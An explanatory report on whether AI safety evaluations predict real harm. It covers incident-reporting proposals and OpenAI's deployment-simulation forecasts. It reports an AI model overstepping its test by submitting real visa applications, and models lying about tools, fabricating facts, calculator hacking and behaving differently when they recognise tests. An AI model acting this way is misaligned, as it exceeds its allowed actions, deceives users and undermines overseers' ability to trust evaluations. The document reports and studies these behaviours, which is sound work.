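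Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and says the harm rates are assumptions, since developers publish few estimates of them. The calculations can therefore show how large a test must be for a given rate, but not which real dangers are too rare for tests to detect.

A threshold decision often depends instead on whether the model can do something at all. Suppose testers reproduce a dangerous result and know that their procedure gives a false alarm 1% of the time. The finding then favours "capable" over "incapable" by about 100 to 1. If the capability appears only rarely, a clean result hardly changes the odds. Kaur warns against comparing this 100 with the factors in the table, because they relate to different questions. For a developer using tests as triggers, one reproduced success can therefore be enough reason to add safeguards, but a clean benchmark is a poor reason to leave them out.

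### Whether anyone acts on the findings

A trigger reduces risk only if somebody responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for such responses. Published in November 2026, it covers 449 reports on advanced models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about identifiable models or developers that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

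The researchers classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

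A company that fixed a fault without announcing it would fail this demanding standard, so the share of findings that companies ignored could be well below 86%. But outsiders can't tell whether a company quietly fixed a fault or ignored it, so they can't confirm that the trigger works. Casper and colleagues suggest formal procedures for responding to a finding and verifying the remedy, borrowed from the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

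The study covers outside evaluations, a minority of those that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, and classes 68% of the evaluations as internal. Companies may respond more readily to their own results, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### Whether the trigger is in the right place

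Suppose a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and no catastrophe follows. The safeguards may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. There might also have been no catastrophe with a much lower or much higher threshold. Critics can object that if every outcome is compatible with the threshold, nobody can show that it is at the right level. Safeguards added after a test also distort any later attempt to compare its results with actual harm.

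A capability threshold alone doesn't give the probability of harm. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in the newsletter ailabwatch, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Safety standards in other industries define risk by the probability of harm as well as its severity, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

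Events can show that a threshold is too lax, so the objection is too strong in one respect. If criminals cause a disaster using a model that stayed below the threshold, then either the threshold was too high or the tests missed something. According to ailabwatch, small-scale misuse of biology or hacking skills will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, at least for models that a company can withdraw. If someone records these smaller cases, they could reveal a lax threshold without a catastrophe.

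A threshold that is too strict is harder to detect, because the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether one would have happened under a looser threshold. The problems it causes are easier to observe. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems, and it could count how often this happens.

Defenders of triggers can also reply that most of the steps between a test and a catastrophe can be checked, even if the catastrophe itself can't. Testers can compare proxy tasks with more realistic ones, as OpenAI did when it followed benchmarks with attacks on a real browser. They can also measure how often their procedure detects a capability in a model known to have it. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and without it nobody can judge how reliable a clean result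 is. Researchers can measure whether a model helps people carry out a difficult task, as they did in a randomised trial with biology novices.

Testers can also attack a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's protections, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The track record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing also has a first case. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated one as Critical in September, so the lesser capability came about seven months earlier. This is only one case in one field, and OpenAI both set the thresholds and judged when models reached them.

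Any of these checks could show that a threshold is in the wrong place. For example, if a model crossed a biology threshold but novices did no better with it than without it, the threshold would look too low. Good results on every check would still not show how many people will try to misuse a model or how many of them the safeguards will stop. That requires records of attempted misuse and its consequences, which no test of the model can provide.

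## The case for government collection of outcome data, and the objections

Developers can see how people use their models but seldom learn what happened afterwards. Hospitals, employers and the police see some of the consequences, but they may not know whether an AI system was involved, or which one. The case for government collection is that a public body could combine these records. It can order companies to report, and companies that would not share records with a competitor may share them with a neutral agency.

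### How the proposals developed

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early version of this case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that companies were deploying AI too quickly for governments to scrutinise it. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure AI, which would include continuously analysing deployed systems for harm and developing measures where none existed. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as recording concrete cases of harm across a country or tracking how much each sector uses AI or spends on it. Governments could run or fund most of the pilots themselves, with little need to compel anyone.

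Later proposals would require more of companies. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), a post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, identifies who holds the relevant information. Hosts, whose servers run a model, know which businesses use it. Application providers know what people do with it, and the people affected know how it affected them. Stein and Dunlop want governments to set reporting standards and compel companies to meet them and to give outside assessors and vetted researchers access. They say AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information with public bodies voluntarily.

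American proposals have focused on incidents. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto (2025) asked Congress to create a national hub for voluntary reports of AI failures and harms.

New York's RAISE Act is one of several laws that already require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. It identifies those models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026), writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responded to the Act in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They think it would be better to consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

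They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't observe how others use the model. They note that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. If a criminal released such a worm, the owners of the infected devices would learn of it before the model's developer did.

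### Three kinds of information, and why to link them

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) set out a more detailed plan in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They divide post-deployment information into three kinds. Integration information shows which applications and industries use a model. Usage information shows what people do with an application, and comes from logs, user feedback or field tests. Impact and incident information covers harms, near-misses and wider effects on society, such as changes in employment.

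Each kind of data is of limited use alone. Suppose three recruitment firms each receive a few complaints from rejected applicants with foreign names. These look like three small problems until integration records show that all three firms use the same model, and usage records show that they use it to rank CVs. Combined, the data reveal one larger problem, which a change to the model could fix everywhere. Stein and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which many companies screen CVs with the same few systems and so may all discriminate against the same people.

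They also want to link information to action. They say incident reporting in healthcare works best when reports lead to standard corrective measures. The US Food and Drug Administration combines data on a drug's effects across the population with individual doctors' observations, and can then require a new warning label or take the drug off the market.

Stein and colleagues list nine data points that governments could start by requesting:

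| Data point | Usual source | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | Hosts | Shows how common AI applications are and how fast they are growing | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Use by economic sector | Hosts | Reveals over-reliance and market concentration in critical sectors | May show competitors where there are gaps in the market |
| Use by region | Hosts | Allows comparison with regional economic outcomes | May show competitors where there are gaps in the market |
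| Downtime | Hosts | Helps limit harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already encourages companies to minimise it |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or CV screening | Application developers | Directs regulators to the most common uses | May show competitors where there are gaps in the market |
| Use of tools, such as a web browser | Application developers | Indicates how far AI could act on its own | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
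| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Application developers | Supports research on flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample because users know they are sharing |
| Misuse statistics, such as refused requests and closed accounts | Mostly observation | Measure the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures |
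| Incident monitoring and reports | Mostly observation | Help prevent repeated failures and respond to crises | Compliance costs, and difficulty defining an incident |

Only the last row would supply outcome data. Most of the others measure exposure or behaviour, which analysts would need as well.

The list doesn't include the model's version or its evaluation results. Stein and colleagues argue that information from before deployment can't fully predict a model's effects, but they don't propose comparing that information with the effects. An agency with all nine data points could describe much of the harm AI was doing without knowing whether any test had predicted it. Developers already hold the missing information, so it would be a small addition to the request. A sound comparison also has statistical requirements.

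Their four recommendations cover how to build such a system. Governments should prioritize incident reports and connect them to how people were using the AI. Since nobody knows in advance which reporting process will work best, an existing office could begin cheaply by searching public sources for cases of harm. Governments might later require reports of major incidents and appoint an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm.

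Governments should also establish ways to obtain the other information, through voluntary agreements, legislation or support for independent researchers. The third recommendation is to request a first set of data points, employ people who can analyse them, and revise the requests based on what proves useful. The last is to encourage technology that makes AI easier to trace, such as watermarks on its output and activity logs for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Stein and colleagues accept that usage data would still be hard to collect at scale from people who run open models on their own hardware.

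### Counting conversations without exposing them

Privacy is the most obvious objection to collecting usage data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and expect nobody else to read it. But an agency often needs only totals, which a company can produce without showing anyone the conversations. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how often a chatbot tells people with chest pain to wait instead of seeking help. The company could proceed as follows:

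1. It removes names, account numbers and contact details from a month's conversations, which stay on its own servers.
2. A program, often itself a language model, reads each conversation and records a few facts, such as the symptom and whether the chatbot advised the user to get help.
3. The program groups similar conversations and counts the people in each group.
4. It drops any group with fewer than, say, 100 people, so that nobody with a rare illness can be recognised.
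5. The company sends the ministry only the totals. For instance, 62,000 people described chest pain and the chatbot told 3,100 of them to wait.

Anthropic's Clio is one example of a system that analyses usage in aggregate.

Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If a company reports that 412 of a hospital's staff asked about depression, and that 411 did when the director is left out, readers can work out that the director asked. Companies can prevent this by adding a random amount to each total. The best-known version is differential privacy, which limits how much any published result can depend on one person. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of a given result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If each person adds at most one to the count, a common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε.

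With ε set at 0.1, the factor is about 1.11 and the noise averages 10 in either direction. That makes no practical difference to a total of 3,100 but would make a total of four meaningless. Dropping small groups also loses small totals like this. These methods therefore suit frequent harms but can hide rare, severe ones. To detect those, an agency would need individual reports from patients, families or hospitals.

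The totals also don't show what happened to the 3,100 people who waited. To find out, someone would have to match their conversations with medical records. One option is for a researcher to submit a program to the organisations that hold the records, which check it, run it on their own systems and send back only the result. Stein and Dunlop mention one such tool, PySyft, which lets researchers use data on a server without seeing them. PySyft can't match records by itself, so the chatbot company and the hospital would still need a lawful way to establish that two records belong to the same person.

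The nonprofit OpenMined signed a research agreement with CAISI in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST explains that researchers increasingly want evaluations to reflect or predict real deployments, but struggle to get real-world or sensitive data. The results will inform voluntary standards, for example on measuring how much AI raises productivity. The research could provide some of the tools for comparing tests with outcomes. But the agreement is only between CAISI and OpenMined, so it doesn't oblige any developer to share usage records.

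Some people object to government monitoring even if nobody's conversations are exposed. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. A program that counts conversations about chest pain could as easily count conversations about a protest. Technology can't solve this problem, but a law could restrict the questions an agency may ask and require it to publish them. Stein and Dunlop also mention that governments could monitor only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect most private conversations, but it would exclude cases such as a man asking an ordinary chatbot about his chest pain.

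### Trade secrets, attackers and cost

Companies may not want to reveal who uses their products and for what, but similar information has been shared before without exposing individual customers. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes them for economic monitoring and research. Stein and colleagues add that making some information public could encourage useful competition. Promising companies full confidentiality is also risky, because conflicts between commercial interests and public safety have arisen where governments did so for other products.

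Checking an evaluation requires harm data for each model, because industry-wide totals don't show whether the harms involved models that passed the test or models that failed it. An agency could give vetted researchers each model's figures under a duty of confidentiality, and publish whether the test had predicted the difference in harm between models.

Incident reports might also help attackers. If a report describes how a criminal got past a safeguard, others could use the same method until the developer fixes the fault, so Stein and colleagues want agencies to coordinate how they share such information. But comparing tests with outcomes doesn't usually require the method of attack. The model, the date, the type and severity of harm, and the amount of use would often be enough, and an agency could withhold the rest.

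Misuse statistics have a different problem, because a company that has to report how many abusive accounts it closed can lower the number by searching less thoroughly. An agency would therefore need to ask how the company searches for misuse as well as how much it finds.

The cost objection is harder to answer because Stein and colleagues give no estimate. They warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent monitors need funding and access. Exempting small companies would limit the burden. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, reserves its strictest duties for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. But a size-based exemption for AI could leave out the small, freely available models that worry Matias and Zhang. Starting with a few data points and dropping the useless ones would limit the cost without excluding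 any type of model.

### Who should collect the data

Testing institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI are obvious candidates to collect outcome data. They have technical staff, test results and agreements with developers. Stein and colleagues suggest extending those agreements to cover post-deployment data. CAISI's latest agreements already let it test models after release, but those tests measure the models' behavior, not its effects on people.

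The institutes also have conflicts of interest. They would be judging the value of their own tests, and CAISI is also industry's primary liaison within the US government, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill for access may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass those developers.

Statistical offices have more distance from the industry and long experience handling confidential data. Britain's can compel businesses to answer its surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017, and the US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about their use of AI. These offices are well placed to measure exposure, but less suited to determining whether a chatbot's advice contributed to a particular heart attack.

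A health regulator could do that better and act on what it found. However, each regulator covers only its own field, while the same chatbot gives medical, legal and financial advice. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments gather reports of AI incidents from the regulators in one place.

An independent board could investigate serious cases in depth. Senator Edward Markey has proposed one in the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member body that would investigate major cyber incidents and study near-misses. It could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but would have no regulatory powers. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them.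 The article also notes that AI companies now largely investigate such breaches themselves. Some evidence for this approach comes from transport, where Stein and colleagues report that safety boards sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries.

A board with subpoena powers could read a developer's test reports alongside the logs of an incident and find out why the tests had missed the danger. But it would study only cases that went wrong or nearly did, so it would learn little about how often a worrying test result was followed by no harm. Without that, it couldn't measure how well tests predict harm.

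No single body covers everything. A sensible division of the work would have a statistical office measure AI use, sector regulators record harms, and a board investigate the worst cases. Testing institutes would supply their evaluation results, and another body would judge how well those results had predicted the harms. All of them would need to identify models in the same way, down to the version.

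Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest, whoever collects the data. They also warn that reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, can lead models to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators therefore can't rely on a model's own account of what it did.

### Whether voluntary reporting is enough

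Companies sometimes report their own failures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

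Voluntary arrangements are also quicker to set up and easier to change, and a promise of anonymity may lead companies to report near-misses they would otherwise keep quiet. Markey's bill includes a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting cyber near-misses. Compulsion can also discourage reporting. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

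The opposing argument is that companies have reason to keep their most serious failures quiet. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that mandatory reporting gives governments information that companies might be reluctant to disclose. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI developers, government evaluators, and the companies that the developers' agents had breached.

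GovAI's evidence also suggests that gaps in the existing mandatory rules make them less useful for important incidents. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

Voluntary reports may be enough for learning from individual failures. Anyone running similar tests can learn from the visa applications, even if other incidents remain secret. But Stein and colleagues expect some companies to be more willing to share than others, so voluntary reports are not enough for comparing models. If a careful developer reports every incident and a careless one reports few, the careful developer's models will look more dangerous. A test that correctly rated those models as safer would then appear to be wrong.

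### What the proposals of 2026 would do

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the US House in June. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which developers it covers. Covered developers would have to report certain events and findings within seven days, and could face fines of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. Reportable items include attempts by a model to evade human control, theft of its weights, and capabilities that could significantly help people make weapons or attack critical computer systems. They also include near-misses in which luck or someone else's action, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm.

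Moran's bill addresses some of the objections about secrecy. It would exempt the reports from freedom-of-information laws and bar governments from using them to regulate or prosecute the developer, except for purposes such as preventing a risk to public safety. These protections might make companies more candid, but they would also make it hard for outside researchers to check the government's conclusions.

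Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act takes a voluntary approach. Under the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would set up a national database of AI flaws. The database could include flaws that had caused no harm, so it would not primarily record outcomes. NIST would separately convene experts to assess whether voluntary tracking of actual incidents would be useful and worth the cost, and would report to Congress within three years.

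The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would report "critical safety incidents" to this official, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Trahan's office in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Only one of the four kinds of incident requires harm to have occurred. The others are unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and some forms of deception by a model against its developer. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a June draft of a different bill that would have sent such reports to the director of CAISI.

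According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for responding to incidents, including those during training. NIST had earlier reviewed the difficulties of post-deployment monitoring in NIST AI 800-4.

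None of these reporting schemes would require anyone to compare evaluation results with later harm. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would make the largest developers submit to assessment by independent, government-licensed verification organisations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts roughly five such developers. An organisation would lose its licence if the catastrophic risk from models it had verified did not stay acceptably low, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to care whether their assessments proved accurate.

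That provision would punish a verifier for missing a danger but not for raising a false alarm, so it could encourage excessive caution. It also applies only to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents are probably too rare to show which assessment methods work.

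Moran's bill would collect some of the data needed to compare test results with real-world harm, since developers would report both dangerous capabilities and actual incidents to the Secretary. But they would not have to report most behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless that behaviour indicates what the model would do in deployment. Developers would therefore have to decide which test results predict real behaviour before reporting them, and the government would not see the results they judged irrelevant.

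## Do test results match how models behave once released?

A developer can check whether its tests predict behaviour, because it has both the test results and the logs of what its models later told users. In the most detailed check yet published, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then counted how often the models did. The researchers did not study whether the misbehaviour harmed anyone.

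### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI did not design its older tests to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. One set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In its safety report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, but Williams and colleagues found harassment in only 0.06% of its replies to ChatGPT users.

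Deployment simulation uses ordinary conversations instead of hard ones, in five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as the developer can make them.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
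4. The developer fixes a set of grading instructions for each known kind. Another model applies them to every reply, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model. The developer then checks the direction, size and coverage of its forecasts.

OpenAI forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, for example, by having it answer messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the method may miss problems that develop over several turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

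### How OpenAI tested the method

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the kinds of misbehaviour were disallowed content, such as hate speech or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

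The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. In the first, they used scores on Challenging Prompts. If a new model did worse than its predecessor on the sexual-content prompts, for example, they forecast that sexual content would become more common. They converted the scores to rates using the relationship between scores and real rates in the three earlier models. In the second, they assumed that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model.

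Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, the team publicly registered three hypotheses: that the simulation would beat the no-change assumption, that it would beat Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

For the first two hypotheses, they scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If a forecast gives a rate of *p*, and *K* of *N* real replies turn out to be bad, the score is

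−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are better, and predicting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. The researchers averaged the difference between two methods' scores across the categories.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

When a rate changed substantially, the simulation usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. Thirteen disallowed-content rates changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all tracked categories, including those without a Challenging Prompts test, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

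The comparison with the older tests slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because all four models had a perfect score on the extremism prompts. Without those cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the older tests seven. Only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, and the team analysed the other nine after the fact.

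Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and model. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with observed rates. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change assumption.

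Individual categories show more of the difference. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

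The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. It also forecast that fabricated facts would become less common, but they became more common. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

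Overall, the simulation did not beat the no-change assumption (*p* = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but the no-change assumption had a slightly better average. Lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking had by far the largest effects on that average.

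Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the nine that changed less. These large changes matter most for safety. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and selecting the categories that did will make a forecast of no change look bad. A developer still has to decide whether to believe the simulation when it forecasts a large change.

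### When the team made the forecasts

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. It then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation, and corrected them. The *p*-values changed each time:

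| Version of the forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first row uses forecasts that OpenAI could have consulted before releasing GPT-5.4, and those forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the improved method, because the team had not seen the outcomes when it made them. The final result against Challenging Prompts has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they corrected the analysis after seeing the data.

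There is less evidence on new kinds of misbehaviour. The team's audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none, as the team had predicted. This supports the third hypothesis only if the auditor detects every new kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which the team assumed. In a retrospective test, an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have caught calculator hacking before release. That was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the auditor has been tested on only one known case.

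### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users start having different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time with the openings of its own real conversations. Any difference between these replies and the real ones had to come from the simulated environment. Any difference between the two simulations had to come from the conversations. The two errors multiply:

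forecast ÷ observed rate = (rate with old openings ÷ rate with new openings) × (rate with new openings ÷ observed rate)

The errors can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low. For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have caused at least an eightfold error in the calculator-hacking forecast. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the real product's. It has since fixed this, but the paper contains no forecast made with the fix and checked against a later release.

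*Safety Under Scaffolding* also suggests that the software around a model affects its behaviour. The paper tested programs that divide a task among several calls to a model, and found one extra safety failure for every 14 cases in which such a program relayed the benchmark's instructions.

Agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, send requests and react to the results. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the response to each action. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. For each one, the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

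They then showed a third model a real session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulated and real sessions with the same model also had similar rates of misbehaviour. These results are good evidence that the simulations were realistic, but the team did not report whether its forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, came true.

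Rates also varied during a single model's deployment, and in the median category they varied more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) during that time, so users may not have caused the variation. Whatever the cause, a single rate may not describe every week of a model's use.

### What the comparison leaves out

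Williams and colleagues analysed only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' applications. People may discuss their most sensitive problems in the excluded chats, and the forecasts may not apply there.

The same automated grader produced both the forecasts and the observed rates. If it misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the two rates can match even though each is half the true rate. The study is therefore only a partial check of predictive validity. The team had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but some graders rely on reading a model's reasoning, a method that will stop working if models learn to hide their intentions.

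The method also misses rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the 3/*n* rule, 200,000 replies without a given behaviour would still be consistent with a rate of 1.5 in 100,000. For the behaviours the team measured, the median error was 1.5-fold.

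OpenAI developed the method, made the forecasts and measured the outcomes. The team reported unfavourable results and its own mistakes, which is reassuring. But outsiders cannot repeat the work without access to the private conversations, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. OpenAI says it has already used the method to find gaps in its tests and inform release decisions.

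### Tests that models can recognise

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asking whether each came from a test or real use. The model classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that it classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests. The clues mentioned in its reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

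The researchers also checked the model's reasoning during the original task for signs that it thought it was being tested. In tests for scheming and for gaming the rules of a task, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about oversight more generally, which researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of these test cases and 0.12% of real conversations.

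None of these figures proves that the model acted differently. The 98.9% to 100% range shows that GPT-5.2 can identify a test when asked, but it may not have considered whether it was being tested while doing the task. Tests also differ from ordinary conversations in ways that affect behaviour directly. For example, a model may make more mistakes on an exam question because the question is hard, whether or not it recognises the exam.

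The mix of tasks can also provide clues. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of recognition, has 413 records from tests and 333 from deployment. About 24% of the test records involve agents, compared with 44% of the deployment records, so a model could do somewhat better than chance on the whole set from the type of task alone.

A model's internal activity can even differ between tests and deployment without affecting its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' answers did not necessarily differ between the two kinds of prompt.

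Changing only what the model is told is a better way to measure the effect on behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), an experiment on how models' own values bias their answers, did this by adding a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost every model then talked more about being tested and gave less biased answers, so telling models about a test can make them look better than they normally are. The effect may differ in size in other tests, because an explicit announcement is a much stronger signal than a clue, and models may also take it as a hint to be careful.

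If the models had already secretly believed that they were in a test, the announcement should have made no difference, but it did. The researchers conclude that hidden awareness probably did not cause the bias they had measured without the announcement.

Alignment tests give more reason for concern. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests. In the OpenAI study, automated monitors judged that this awareness affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. Deployment simulation reduces the problem because its prompts come from real users, but it cannot show what a model would do in dangerous situations that users have not yet created.

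### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues used for their risk estimates. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, a little better than guessing.

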